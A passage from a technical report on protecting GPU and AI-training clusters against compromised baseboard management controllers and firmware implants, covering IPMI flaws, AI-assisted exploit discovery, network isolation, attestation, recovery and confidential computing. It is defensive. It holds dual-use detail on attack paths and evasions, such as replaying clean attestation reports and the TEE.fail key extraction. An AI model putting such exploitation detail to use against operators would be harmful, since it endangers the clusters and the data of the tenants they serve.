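Separate teams have made the same mistake in implementing IPMI. Moore found that three vendors' code lacked a check on session protections. The flaw is easiest to exploit in the implementation whose session identifiers an intruder can predict.

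An operator with servers from all three vendors would therefore have the flaw on every server, but an intruder might be able to use it on only some of them and would need to adapt the exploit for each. Moore's finding does not show how often separate codebases share a flaw, because Moore reports the three that lack the check but does not report how many were examined.

### Has AI made exploit chains cheaper?

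Diversity of systems protects sites partly because an attacker must repeat the same work for each kind of system. It protects them less if AI can do that work with little effort.

Moore's audit gives the most detailed account of such work on BMCs. In one month, the team's AI models processed 38 billion tokens (fragments of text) while examining the 282 firmware versions. Half of the tokens were used to measure how many devices were exposed, 6% to develop exploits, and 5% to unpack and analyse firmware.

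Most of the 620 leads the team recorded were wrong. At a first pass it set aside 210, including known vulnerabilities, default passwords and flaws it had already confirmed. It wrote up 396 failed experiments and ended with the 123 confirmed flaws. The team made these counts on different dates, so they do not give a success rate, but they show that people or further tests had to check many plausible but mistaken results. In one case, an exploit for an HPE controller had no visible effect until the team worked out that the running program was arranged differently in memory from the firmware file.

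The audit had no comparison group working without AI, so it does not measure how much effort the models saved. But a few specialists covered that much firmware in a month, which is strong evidence that the search now takes less effort. In Eclypsium's *BTS #80*, a podcast from August 2026, Vlad Babkin says that a tool for collecting IPMI password hashes took a few days to write before AI and would now probably take much less time. Babkin also thinks AI is better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of equipment, but the slow progress of BMC patches is consistent with Babkin's view of fixes.

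AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. Nanos and colleagues quote Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, as saying that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret." When Moore's team gave eight models the same piece of HPE code, all eight reported the same six of the 12 weaknesses on the team's list. Only two of the 12 were reported by one model alone. An attacker who used any of the eight models would probably have found the six that they all reported.

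A hint about a flaw may be enough for an attacker to find it before a patch is public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents did this from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned. This matters for open-source firmware such as OpenBMC and EDK II, because an attacker's agents can search the public code while server makers are still preparing their updates.

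### What the vulnerability counts show

If AI were finding many more flaws, one might expect the number of published vulnerabilities to rise. In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues looked for such a rise and found no clear change in quarterly counts for NVIDIA's GPU driver and CUDA software, PyTorch, Kubernetes or Docker. The result for the Linux kernel was mixed.

Nanos and colleagues did find that published vulnerabilities rose significantly among members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models to find flaws, compared with similar organisations. They also found an increase in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, which they attribute mainly to that software's rapid growth and change. They warn that they ran many tests, so some would have shown an effect by chance.

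These counts are a weak measure of what attackers can do. They include a flaw only after someone has reported it and reviewers have processed it, and Nanos and colleagues say reviewers are overwhelmed. The counts also exclude BMC firmware. And attackers could be exploiting each flaw much faster even if the number of new flaws stays steady.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published later, at the end of September, does find that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the flaws AI discovers are also more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Flaws of this kind are especially useful at the start of a chain.

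By November, Google had also found attackers using AI to exploit known flaws. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a framework that analyses a patch and generates an exploit for the flaw it fixes. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly using AI across their operations. These findings and the print-server campaign outweigh the flat counts from August, at least for ordinary software with known flaws.

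### Adapting an exploit to another build

An attacker who wants to reuse a chain at many sites mostly needs to adapt an exploit that already works. *CrossPloit* (2026) tests this on Python web applications. It gives AI agents a working demonstration of a flaw in one version of a program and asks them to make it work on another version. Running 19 set-ups on 127 cases cost about $926 in total, or roughly 40 cents per attempt, including failed attempts. The agents also had the source code and a running copy of the target version, which an attacker may not have for a server's firmware.

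The closest experiment to firmware was done on phones. *Aftershock* (2026) used AI agents to build Android exploits from fixes that the Linux kernel's developers had already published. It verified 17 working exploits and tested how well these could be adapted to other kernel versions and moved from a simulated phone to real ones. Across eight combinations of flaw and device, the fixes took a median of 181 days to reach the firmware of Google's Pixel phones.

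Server firmware has the same kind of delay. If agents can turn a public fix into an exploit within hours or days, an attacker could have months to adapt it to one maker's build after another. Agents may find it harder to test exploits against BMC firmware, since this requires the hardware or a good simulation of it. Moore's team started only six of its firmware images in a full simulation, although it could run individual programs from 69. But an attacker has to solve this problem only once for each build, and can then use the exploit at every site that runs that build.

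## Which measures keep intruders out?

An intruder with a working exploit still needs a path to the flaw and often a credential. Operators can remove many of these paths and credentials without waiting for a server maker's patch. Moore ends the *Lights Out* talk with a ranked list of six measures for BMCs. Moore justifies the measures by flaws the team found, but the talk has no figures for what each measure would cost or how many break-ins it would prevent. The ranking is therefore expert judgement, as is most advice on this subject.

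### Closing the paths to a BMC

Two of Moore's six items amount to turning off IPMI. Counting them as one, and adding the address filter that Moore suggests for Redfish, gives this list:

| Measure | Path it closes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off IPMI over the network | The password-hash leak and the flaws in the IPMI login | Redfish, SSH and other services |
| Accept Redfish requests only from named addresses | Attacks on the web login from elsewhere on the network | An intruder on one of the named machines |
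| Close the host's channel to the BMC | Commands from root on the host without a BMC password | Hardware bridges and any network link inside the chassis |
| Set a unique username and password on each BMC | Reuse of one stolen login on other BMCs | Flaws that skip the password check |
| Use a dedicated network port | Access to the BMC through the server's ordinary network | Anyone on the management network |
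| Give each BMC its own network | Attacks by one BMC on another | The management servers, which must reach them all |

Turning off IPMI removes the hash leak. Many organisations seem able to do without the protocol, since 44% of the devices in Moore's corporate sample did not respond to IPMI requests, although firewalls may have hidden some that still use it. A site whose monitoring or installation software relies on IPMI has to move that software to Redfish first.

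BMCs often run other services too. In Moore's internet scan, 42% of hosts answered on a remote-console or virtual-media service, 18% on SNMP and 12% on a serial console. Operators should turn off any of these services they don't use.

If IPMI has to stay on, IBM's *IPMI best practices* recommends confining it to a management VLAN, a virtual network that switches keep separate from others on the same cabling. IBM also recommends cipher suite 17, a set of algorithms with a newer hash function than the usual suite 3. But the BMC still reveals a password hash before login, and Moore reports that a free program can now use GPUs to guess passwords from the newer kind of hash too. The stronger suite therefore does little to protect a weak password.

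The address filter for Redfish works best on a separate device, such as a firewall or an access proxy. CISA explains in its guidance on *BOD 23-02*, a 2023 directive about exposed management interfaces, that a separate check still protects an interface that has a flaw or that an intruder has taken over. Chamorro and Weekly describe how Cloudflare staff must reach a management network through intermediate machines called jump hosts, with a separate service checking their identity.

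Address filters protect IPMI less well than Redfish. IPMI uses UDP, so a sender can put a false address on a packet unless the network blocks such packets. Moore found BMCs that recognise an open session only by its number and ignore the address a command comes from. Redfish uses TCP, which requires an exchange of packets before the first request, so forging an address is much harder.

Closing the host's channel to the BMC matters most where outsiders have root on the host. Moore also advises operators to stop the host's operating system from loading the drivers for this channel. An intruder with root can usually load them again, so the operator should close the channel on the BMC side as well. Tools on the host can then no longer read sensors or update firmware through it. Cloudflare has kept some of these functions by limiting which programs on a host can call the BMC. This works for a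 company that controls its own hosts, but not for a provider whose tenants have root.

Unique usernames help because a BMC returns a hash only for an account that exists. An attacker who has to guess the whole of a random 12-character username of lowercase letters and digits faces 36^12, or about 4.7 × 10^18, possibilities. But firmware with the timing flaw that NVIDIA's researchers found lets an attacker guess one character at a time. That would need at most 12 × 36, or 432, different guesses, each repeated enough times to measure the delay, so the password still has to withstand guessing on its own.

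Managing thousands of different logins takes work because most BMCs, according to NSA and CISA, do not connect to an organisation's central account system, so staff or scripts have to set and change the credentials on each one. The store that holds all the passwords also becomes a target, like the secret with 136 keys at Hugging Face. Cloudflare disables the default accounts and regularly changes the passwords of the accounts it keeps.

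A dedicated management port needs its own cable and switch port. For 1,000 servers with one baseboard management controller (BMC) each, that means 1,000 cables and at least 21 switches with 48 ports each. If a shared port is unavoidable, Dell recommends using a VLAN to separate management traffic from the host's. An intruder may be able to switch a BMC from the dedicated port back to the shared one. According to Moore, this takes administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco controllers, but an operator account is enough on Huawei's.

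### Why one flat management network is not enough

On a flat network, every device can contact every other. A firewall between such a network and the internet keeps outsiders from contacting the BMCs directly, but traffic between BMCs never passes through it. An intruder who gets in by another route, such as a rented server or a stolen staff login, can therefore attack all the BMCs.

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers, eight to a rack, and an intruder has taken over one BMC. The number of other BMCs that it can contact directly depends on how the operator has divided the management network:

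| Management network | One BMC per server | Three BMCs per server |
|---|---|---|
| One flat network | 999 | 2,999 |
| One network per rack | 7 | 23 |
| One network per server | 0 | 2 |
| One network per BMC | 0 | 0 |

The last column applies to servers like the DGX B300. Dividing the network by rack removes more than 99% of the paths, so it helps a great deal even when an operator cannot isolate every BMC.

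An intruder who can contact a BMC can't always take it over. In Moore's corporate sample, 29.2% of devices could be taken over without a credential. At that rate, about 292 of the 999 BMCs would be vulnerable. But if all the servers run the same firmware with the same settings, the flaw that let the intruder into the first BMC will probably work on nearly all the others. A password shared across the servers would also give the intruder access to them.

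Even with one network per BMC, the management servers can contact every BMC, so an intruder who takes over one of these servers can do the same, as in the first row. The BMCs also send data to these servers, and a compromised BMC could exploit a flaw in the software that reads that data. Firewall rules should let the management servers open connections to the BMCs but block connections in the other direction, apart from a few necessary services such as alerts.

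An intruder might also avoid the management network by going from a BMC to its host, breaking into other hosts over the cluster's ordinary network, and then sending commands to their BMCs. Isolating the BMCs does not block this route, so the operator also has to close each host's channel to its BMC.

Moore recommends a VLAN for each device only "where the topology allows it". Ethernet's standard VLAN label allows 4,094 networks, so a site with 3,000 BMCs would use almost three-quarters of them, and a site with more than 4,094 BMCs would run out. Many switches offer an alternative called port isolation, which blocks traffic between devices on the same network but lets them all reach a management server. Staff have to preserve these rules whenever they replace a switch or move a server, and a mistake could cut them off from a BMC during an outage.

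The figures in the table are calculations of how far an intruder could reach. Moore gives no measurements of how often isolation has stopped one.

### What US agencies ask of operators

On 14 June 2023 the NSA and CISA released a guide called *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*. CISA encourages every organisation that manages servers to follow it, but the guide is advice and binds nobody. The mitigations listed by NSA (2023) fall into three groups: credentials and configuration, updates and integrity monitoring, and network separation. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes the advice in more detail. On access, the agencies tell operators to:

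- change default credentials as soon as possible and give each administrator a separate account where the BMC supports it
- put BMC connections on a VLAN and limit which machines can communicate with them
- block the BMC's access to the internet, or allow only update traffic while an update downloads
- patch and protect unused BMCs as well, because someone may connect one by accident

Putting all 1,000 BMCs in the example on one VLAN satisfies the second point only if the limit on communication also applies between BMCs. Otherwise, the network is still flat.

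CISA's *BOD 23-02*, which came out a day before the guide, is compulsory, but only for civilian agencies of the US federal government. It covers management interfaces on servers, routers, firewalls and similar equipment that use network protocols for remote management over the public internet. CISA scans for such interfaces and notifies the agencies that have them. Within 14 days of a notification, or of finding an interface itself, an agency must do at least one of two things:

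1. make the interface accessible only from an internal network
2. put it behind a separate access check, as part of a design in which no network counts as safe by default

CISA prefers the second option but acknowledges that the first may be quicker. An agency that cannot meet the deadline must submit a plan to fix the problem.

The directive also covers systems that companies host for an agency, which usually includes rented infrastructure. A GPU cloud could therefore have to comply for servers that a civilian agency rents. The directive does not apply to national security systems, certain defence and intelligence systems, or a cluster that a company runs for its own use.

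A flat management network can comply with CISA's directive, which was written for management interfaces exposed to the internet. CISA counts an interface as removed from the internet if a VLAN, an internal address or a firewall prevents direct access from outside. It recommends an isolated management network but does not require one. The directive's 14-day deadline does not apply to a BMC that only an insider or another BMC can reach.

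The newest of the three documents is also the only one about large clusters. NIST, the US standards agency, released its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) on 4 May. It takes the government's standard security controls for moderately sensitive systems and adapts 60 of them to supercomputers and AI training systems. It is meant for security managers, compliance officers, system administrators and the federal programme managers responsible for such systems. Organisations outside government can use it voluntarily.

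*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the draft of the same document, divides a cluster into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. Only administrators may enter the management zone, and they should connect through an approved gateway, over networks or VLANs separate from users'. Users may enter only the computing servers that the scheduler has assigned to them. Everyone needs multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) to enter the system, but not necessarily to move between servers afterwards.

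The draft relaxes several security measures to preserve speed. Encrypting traffic inside the cluster may not yet be practical, so Guo and colleagues suggest using private networks instead. Operators may also log less where the volume would slow the system, but should prioritise detailed logs from the management zone. These allowances are based on reasoning, and the draft gives no measurements of the slowdown.

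The draft does not mention baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Putting them in the management zone would separate them from users, but the operator would still have to decide whether they can contact one another. Guo and colleagues say that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay, so a GPU cloud cannot rely on this one alone.

### Hardening the orchestration layer

An admission policy can block privileged pods and pods that mount the server's disk, a safeguard missing at Hugging Face. Storage drivers and GPU software often need such pods, so the operator has to make exceptions. Each exception should cover one named program, because an intruder who can create pods under a broad exception can bypass the policy. The policy also does not stop container escapes like NVIDIAScape.

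Kubernetes normally lets every pod contact every other pod. With a default-deny policy, the operator blocks all traffic and then permits only the connections that each program needs. Nanos and colleagues found no properly enforced policy of this kind at the provider where they demonstrated an attack on another tenant. Setting one up takes time because staff must identify which connections each program uses, and a missing permission breaks the program. The policy controls traffic between pods, so the operator still needs separate rules for the servers' own services and for the management network.

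The system that holds the data needs to limit what each service credential can access. If the monitoring database had restricted each dashboard's key to one tenant, the SemiAnalysis testers could not have used their key to read other customers' records. Similarly, a separate credential for each cluster would have kept the intruder at Hugging Face from using a single credential to enter several clusters.

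In one attempt described in OpenAI's report, Kubernetes rejected requests made with a server's stolen credentials. This is the closest thing to a measured effect, but one attempt is too little evidence to show how often narrow access rights stop an intruder, especially since other attempts succeeded.

On InfiniBand, the operator has to set the management and administration keys and remove tenants from the default partition, because adding a private partition is not enough. A wrong setting can also break the cluster's own traffic, so before handing over a cluster, staff should test that its servers can reach one another and cannot see anyone else's. The keys don't help if an intruder takes over the program that manages the fabric.

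The flaw in Ironic showed why the right to install a server should not include the right to send arbitrary commands to its BMC. A data centre operator can separate these rights both in the installation software and on the BMC. For example, the software could use an operator-level account for daily work, such as restarting servers, and an administrator account only for firmware updates and changes to settings.

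This division follows from how the Ironic flaw worked, but these sources report no test of it as a defence. It would make it harder for an intruder with the lesser account to change BMC accounts or plant an implant, but the intruder could still restart a server from an altered image. The BMC may also not enforce the privilege levels written in its firmware. Operators would have to manage a second set of credentials, and some installation programs may not support two accounts per BMC.

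### Renting whole machines or sharing servers

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake can immediately expose one tenant's data to another. By that standard, using only containers to separate tenants on a shared server is the weakest arrangement.

| What the tenant rents | What separates tenants on the server | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
| A container on a shared server | One operating-system kernel and the container software | Escape from the container |
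| A virtual machine on a shared server | The hypervisor | Escape from the virtual machine |
| A whole machine | Only one tenant uses it at a time | Access to the BMC or DPU, and changes left for the next tenant |

A provider can give each tenant a virtual machine and run the tenant's containers inside it. The providers where SemiAnalysis escaped from containers had this second barrier, but SemiAnalysis did not test it. Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines safer than containers but still risky as the only separation between tenants.

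A customer who rents a whole machine does not share the server with other customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI companies rent this way and generally give the provider's staff only read access to their systems. This better protects them against other customers and against an intruder who has stolen a staff login. But the provider's staff may still control the BMCs, so read-only access to the operating system does not rule out attacks that reach the host through the BMC.

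The weakness of whole-machine rental is that the tenant has root on the physical host, which BlueField DPUs trust by default. Nanos and colleagues recommend that providers check the mode of every DPU and close the host's management link to it. They also recommend reinstalling the DPU's software and firmware between tenants.

Shared networks and storage need their own separation under all three arrangements. GPU memory also needs to be cleared between users, as Guo and colleagues recommend in their draft.

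Renting whole servers costs more for small jobs, because a tenant who needs one GPU has to rent all eight in a typical AI server, and no other customer can use the idle seven. Reinstalling the host and both DPUs also takes the server out of service between customers. These drawbacks matter little to a company training a large model, because it fills whole servers anyway and keeps them for months.

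Renting a whole machine is probably the safest choice for valuable model weights if the operator has closed the paths to the BMC and the DPU. If those paths are open, it may be less safe than renting a virtual machine, because a virtual machine's tenant has no root access to the physical host and so has more difficulty altering the host's firmware.

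## How can an operator verify firmware and recover from an implant?

Closing the paths to a BMC does not remove an implant that is already there. An operator cannot rely on the version number the BMC reports to find one, because an implant can falsify it, as iLOBleed did. To be reliable, a check must start from a component the intruder cannot alter, and a repair must not depend on the compromised controller.

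### From the first code to the operating system

The component where the checks start is called a root of trust. It is usually a small circuit running code that its maker fixed permanently in the chip. It can sit inside the processor it protects or in a separate chip beside it. When the server receives power, the checks run in this order:

1. The root of trust reads the first piece of firmware from flash and checks its digital signature, using a public key that the hardware protects from change.
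2. If the signature is valid, the processor runs that firmware. If not, the processor stays off or starts from a backup copy.
3. The first piece of firmware checks the second before running it, and so on up to the operating system.

This sequence is called a chain of trust, and it ends at the first stage that runs the next one without checking it. Supermicro advertised a root of trust for the BMC on one of its motherboards. But *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) found that the start-up checks covered only the BMC's boot loader, so the BMC ran an altered Linux kernel.

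Updates also need a signature check before they are written to flash. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft of the main US guidance on this subject, sets out two separate requirements, that the update come from the manufacturer and that the owner have approved it. An intruder with a stolen administrator account may be able to meet both by installing a genuine old version with a known flaw.

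The hardware can block older firmware by storing a minimum version number that only rises and refusing any version below it. But then an operator cannot easily return to an earlier version when a new release causes faults. Regenscheid's draft allows for a special rollback procedure, which might require someone to be at the machine.

The root of trust itself has no such check, and Regenscheid writes that "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Makers therefore keep it small and either make its code unchangeable or verify every change. An intruder cannot rewrite unchangeable code, but the maker cannot fix mistakes in it either.

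### Secure boot and measured boot

The chain described above is a form of secure boot, which blocks firmware that fails a check. Measured boot only records what ran. Each stage computes and stores a hash of the next stage before running it. Measured boot lets the server start whatever the hashes are, so someone has to examine the record afterwards. A server can use both secure boot and measured boot.

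Servers commonly keep this record in a TPM, a security chip with registers that software can add to but cannot set freely. For each new measurement *m*, the TPM replaces a register's value *r* with hash(*r*, *m*), so the final value depends on every measurement and their order. Malicious code that runs late in start-up can add measurements, but it cannot compute one that would give the register the value it has after a clean start.

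Secure boot needs only a short list of trusted keys, whereas measured boot needs a list of expected hashes that changes with every update. But measured boot can reveal problems that a valid signature does not rule out, such as an outdated version or a changed setting.

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed report from a device of the firmware it is running. Devices from different makers can produce these reports in a common format called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The *SPDM Specification* from DMTF, an industry group that writes management standards, defines the messages. They became an international standard in February with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

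The switch trays in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL racks, which connect the GPUs to one another, are a good example. According to NVIDIA, each tray has separate root-of-trust chips for the BMC, the UEFI firmware, the two NVLink switch chips and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. An attestation works as follows:

1. The operator's verifier, a program on another machine, logs in to the tray's BMC over Redfish and sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
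2. The BMC passes the request to a root-of-trust chip.
3. That chip signs its measurements together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves it.
4. The BMC sends the result back. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce, and a chain of certificates that leads to NVIDIA.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that NVIDIA publishes for each approved firmware version.
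6. The operator's management software admits the tray to the cluster or puts it in quarantine.

The BMC relays the messages but does not have the signing keys, so a compromised BMC cannot alter a report without invalidating the signature. It can still block a report, so the verifier should treat a missing report as a failed check.

The nonce prevents the BMC from replaying a report from before the intrusion. However, one of the tray's interfaces lets the caller omit the nonce, in which case the BMC generates it. A compromised BMC could then reuse an earlier nonce along with the clean report that matched it, so operators should always supply their own.

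The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) allows an operator to respond to a failed check by repairing the device, isolating it, admitting it with reduced functions or disabling it. In an AI cluster, the scheduler could withhold jobs and the storage system could withhold credentials until a server passes, which would keep model weights off an altered server.

The specification also lets a BMC act as the verifier for the other devices in its server. This saves equipment, but an intruder who takes over the BMC also controls whether those devices pass verification. A verifier outside the server avoids this problem, although it also needs strong protection.

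Some mismatches are harmless. The tray's two switch chips share one set of reference values, and NVIDIA notes that the chips may briefly run different versions during an update. If an operator checks 5,000 components a day and one in 1,000 gives a harmless mismatch, staff would get five false alarms a day and might start readmitting machines without investigating.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

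Attestation would be worthless if altered firmware could sign with the genuine version's key. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) standard prevents this by deriving keys from the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* defines the first step, and Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes how phones extend it through later stages.

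Each chip contains a unique secret *s*, which the maker usually stores in fuses during production. At start-up, unchangeable code combines this secret with *h*₁, the hash of the first changeable firmware:

*c*₁ = f(*s*, *h*₁)

The code then blocks access to *s* and passes *c*₁ to that firmware, which computes *c*₂ = f(*c*₁, *h*₂) for the next stage, and so on. Each stage derives its keys from the value it receives. If an intruder changes one stage, that stage and all later ones receive different values, so their keys no longer match the certificates for the approved firmware.

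DICE does not help if an intruder takes over approved firmware while it is running. The hash was correct when the chip computed it, so the intruder can use the genuine keys.

### Protect, detect, recover

In May 2018, NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) announced the final version of the guidance that Regenscheid had drafted, Special Publication 800-193. It gives the makers of servers and components three duties:

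- **Protect** firmware and important settings from unauthorised changes, for example by checking signatures on updates.
- **Detect** changes that occur anyway.
- **Recover** by restoring a known good state.

Regenscheid's draft applies these duties to each device, since a server may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware. Under it, a server is resilient only if every device it needs to work meets all three. A server with a well-protected BMC and an unprotected network card would not qualify. Small parts without a root of trust can rely on a neighbouring device if that device meets the guidelines.

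Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their own processors. Microsoft says it founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. In the CHIPS Alliance specification, *Caliptra*, the core design measures firmware and provides the chip's identity. A larger version, the Caliptra Subsystem, adds updates and recovery.

Placing the root of trust inside the same chip as the processor makes physical attacks harder. If the root of trust is a separate chip, an attacker with access to the motherboard can attach a device to the flash memory's wires and send the root of trust clean firmware while the processor runs something else. The specification does not cover attacks that open the chip's packaging.

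CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 in October 2025. It adds signatures designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and a recovery method called streaming boot, which lets a chip receive its firmware from elsewhere in the server instead of depending on its own flash.

### Reviews by outside experts

An approved version can still contain flaws, so its quality depends partly on who has examined it. In the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. review programme, independent security companies examine a maker's firmware. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), each review begins with a description of likely attacks and has up to three levels. Reviewers look for flaws that could compromise a component at the first level, examine how components interact at the second, and test resistance to physical attack at the third. In one recent third-level review,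 the team tried to skip a chip's firmware checks using electrical or similar disturbances, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

The reviews do not give products a pass or fail. The maker decides whether to publish the short report, which may list unresolved flaws. A new firmware release needs a further review. A buyer should therefore check which version was reviewed, at which level, and which flaws remained unresolved. NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers, has audited Caliptra's firmware under the programme.

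### Support in current AI hardware

NVIDIA documents attestation for much of its current equipment. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the network products that support it, and *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* covers the DPU. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 release notes list the files that come with each firmware release.

| Hardware | Documented support |
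|---|---|
| GB200 NVL switch trays | SPDM reports on BMC, UEFI, FPGA and switch firmware, and a TPM record of boot loaders and some UEFI settings |
| GB300 NVL72 | Firmware for separate root-of-trust chips, a file of reference values and a recovery package |
| BlueField-3 DPU | SPDM reports from one root of trust for the processor and network parts, and from another for the DPU's BMC |
| ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards | SPDM reports |
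| NVLink 6 switch chips | SPDM reports |

These functions protect a cluster only if the operator runs a verifier and acts on the results. NVIDIA supplies the firmware and the reference values, so an intruder who could alter both at the source would pass every check.

It is less clear which AI accelerators contain Caliptra. Microsoft reports broad adoption, but support from AMD, Google and NVIDIA does not mean that every accelerator they sell contains it. A buyer has to ask whether the specific chip does, and whether its maker publishes reference values and a way to restore the firmware.

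### What the checks miss

| Intrusion | Signature check | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware in flash | Blocks it if the chain covers that part | Reveals it if a root of trust measures that part |
| Genuine old version with a known flaw | Blocks it only with a minimum version number | Reveals it if the operator has removed that version from the approved list |
| Firmware signed with a stolen key | Accepts it | Reveals it if the hash is not on the approved list |
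| Unknown flaw in the current version | Accepts it | Reports the approved version |
| Code that runs only in memory | Does not see it | Usually misses it |
| Added account or changed setting | Usually does not see it | Reveals it only if the measurements include settings |

The flaw in EDK II's network-boot code shows the limits of both methods. A vulnerable server runs correctly signed firmware with the expected hash, and the attack changes that firmware only after it has started. The hijacked firmware also measures the next stage, so an intruder might make it start an altered operating system while recording the hash of the approved one.

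Attestation would still help repair such a flaw. Once a fix is available, the operator can remove the old hashes from the approved list and find every server that has not received the update, without relying on version numbers from the BMC.

The programs that check signatures can have flaws too, as Supermicro's three rounds of fixes showed. Ivanov found that one board accepted a downgrade to an older release. After the final fixes, Ivanov noted that Supermicro was still signing with the same keys, so the flawed versions still have valid signatures. The new software blocks them for other reasons, but revoking the old keys and signing with new ones would have added a second barrier.

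Moore found a memory error in the code that one maker's BMC uses to verify updates, so a malicious update can attack the program that is supposed to reject it. Having a separate chip check the firmware at the next start is therefore valuable even when the BMC has already checked the update.

### Removing an implant

The first step is to isolate the server's management ports and stop giving it work. If investigators need evidence, they should copy the flash before anyone repairs it. The operator then has several ways to restore the firmware:

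| Method | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Update through the BMC | Fast and remote | A compromised BMC can fake the update |
| Automatic restoration by a root of trust | Fast, and does not rely on the BMC's firmware | Needs suitable hardware and a clean backup |
| Rewriting the flash with an external programmer | Does not run any code on the BMC | A technician has to open the server |
| Replacing the board or component | Works when the root of trust is itself in doubt | Costs the most and needs spare parts |

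A firmware backup can also contain an implant. In NVIDIA's GB200 switch trays, each protected component has two flash stores. Its root of trust measures both, so the operator can check the spare copy before relying on it.

Some recovery methods accept new firmware only when someone is physically present. According to Regenscheid's draft, a remote console does not meet this requirement. If it did, an intruder who controlled the BMC could pose as an on-site technician.

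Manual recovery is slow at the scale of an AI cluster. If rewriting the firmware on each of the 1,728 BMCs in NVIDIA's DGX B300 reference design took half an hour, the job would take 864 hours. Ten technicians working eight-hour days would need about 11 days, so a large site needs automatic recovery for most machines and manual recovery for the rest.

An intruder's program can be stored in the BMC's settings, so it can survive a firmware replacement that keeps them. The operator should erase the whole writable area and rebuild the settings from a trusted template, not from a copy taken from that BMC. The operator also has to replace the passwords stored on the BMC and any identical passwords used elsewhere.

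A network card or DPU with altered firmware could compromise the clean BMC again. Before returning the server to the cluster, the operator should therefore verify every component that can attest to its firmware, and replace those that cannot or rewrite their firmware.

### Between tenants

On bare metal, operators should do some of this work at every change of tenant, even without signs of an intrusion. Cloudborne, a test that Moore lists among the BMC research of 2019, showed why. Eclypsium made a harmless change to the BMC firmware of a rented IBM server and added an account. When its researchers rented the machine again, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there.

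IBM responded by rewriting every BMC's firmware between customers, even if the BMC reported the current version. It also erased the BMCs' logs and changed their passwords. IBM was right to ignore the reported version, and attestation by a separate root of trust can confirm that such a rewrite succeeded.

A provider with suitable hardware could clean a server in this order:

1. Cut off the departing tenant's access and move the server to an isolated network.
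2. Rewrite the firmware of the BMC, host and DPUs, whatever versions they report.
3. Erase their settings and create new BMC credentials.
4. Disconnect the power completely, so that the BMC restarts too and nothing survives in its memory.
5. Request new attestations with new nonces, and admit the server only if every component passes.

This takes time, during which the provider earns nothing from the machine. Commercial tools can shorten the checking. Eclypsium sells one that compares firmware with a database of more than 30 million known good files, and claims that it returns machines to service "in minutes rather than days". The reliability of the comparison depends on how the tool obtains the firmware, since a compromised BMC could supply a clean copy instead of the installed firmware.

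### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to keep a tenant's data secret even from whoever controls the host. The server's processor encrypts the memory of the tenant's virtual machine, and NVIDIA's GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation. The virtual machine and the GPU use SPDM to agree on keys, then encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU blocks outside access to its own memory.

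A compromised BMC that read the host's memory directly would therefore find only encrypted data from the virtual machine. If the intruder restarted the host with an altered operating system, that system could not read the virtual machine's memory either. The tenant's keys should also stay out of reach if the tenant releases them only after a successful attestation.

The intruder could still switch the server off, slow it down or corrupt its firmware. Confidential computing also does not protect weights that the tenant stores unencrypted elsewhere, or data leaked by a flawed program inside the virtual machine.

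The tenant has to verify both the processor's attestation and the GPU's. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and fuses but does not directly check the driver in the virtual machine. An altered driver could expose the keys it shares with the GPU, so the processor's attestation has to cover the driver.

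In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from systems protected by Intel's and AMD's technology, including attestation keys in some cases. With those keys they could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, so that a workload ran without protection while its owner received false proof that it was protected.

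TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so a dishonest technician or provider could carry it out, but an intruder who has only taken over a BMC could not. Remote attackers may be able to exploit other weaknesses, such as the AMD processor flaws mentioned earlier. A tenant should therefore require current processor firmware before releasing its keys, and still needs a provider that controls who can open the servers.

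## How can one flaw be kept from reaching every site?

An operator with many sites can limit the damage from a shared flaw by repairing it quickly and by keeping the sites isolated enough that an intruder at one cannot reach the others. Repair depends on several other companies, but the operator can do most of the isolation itself. Isolation also helps against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

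### From the first fix to the last server

A fix for shared firmware may pass through four organisations:

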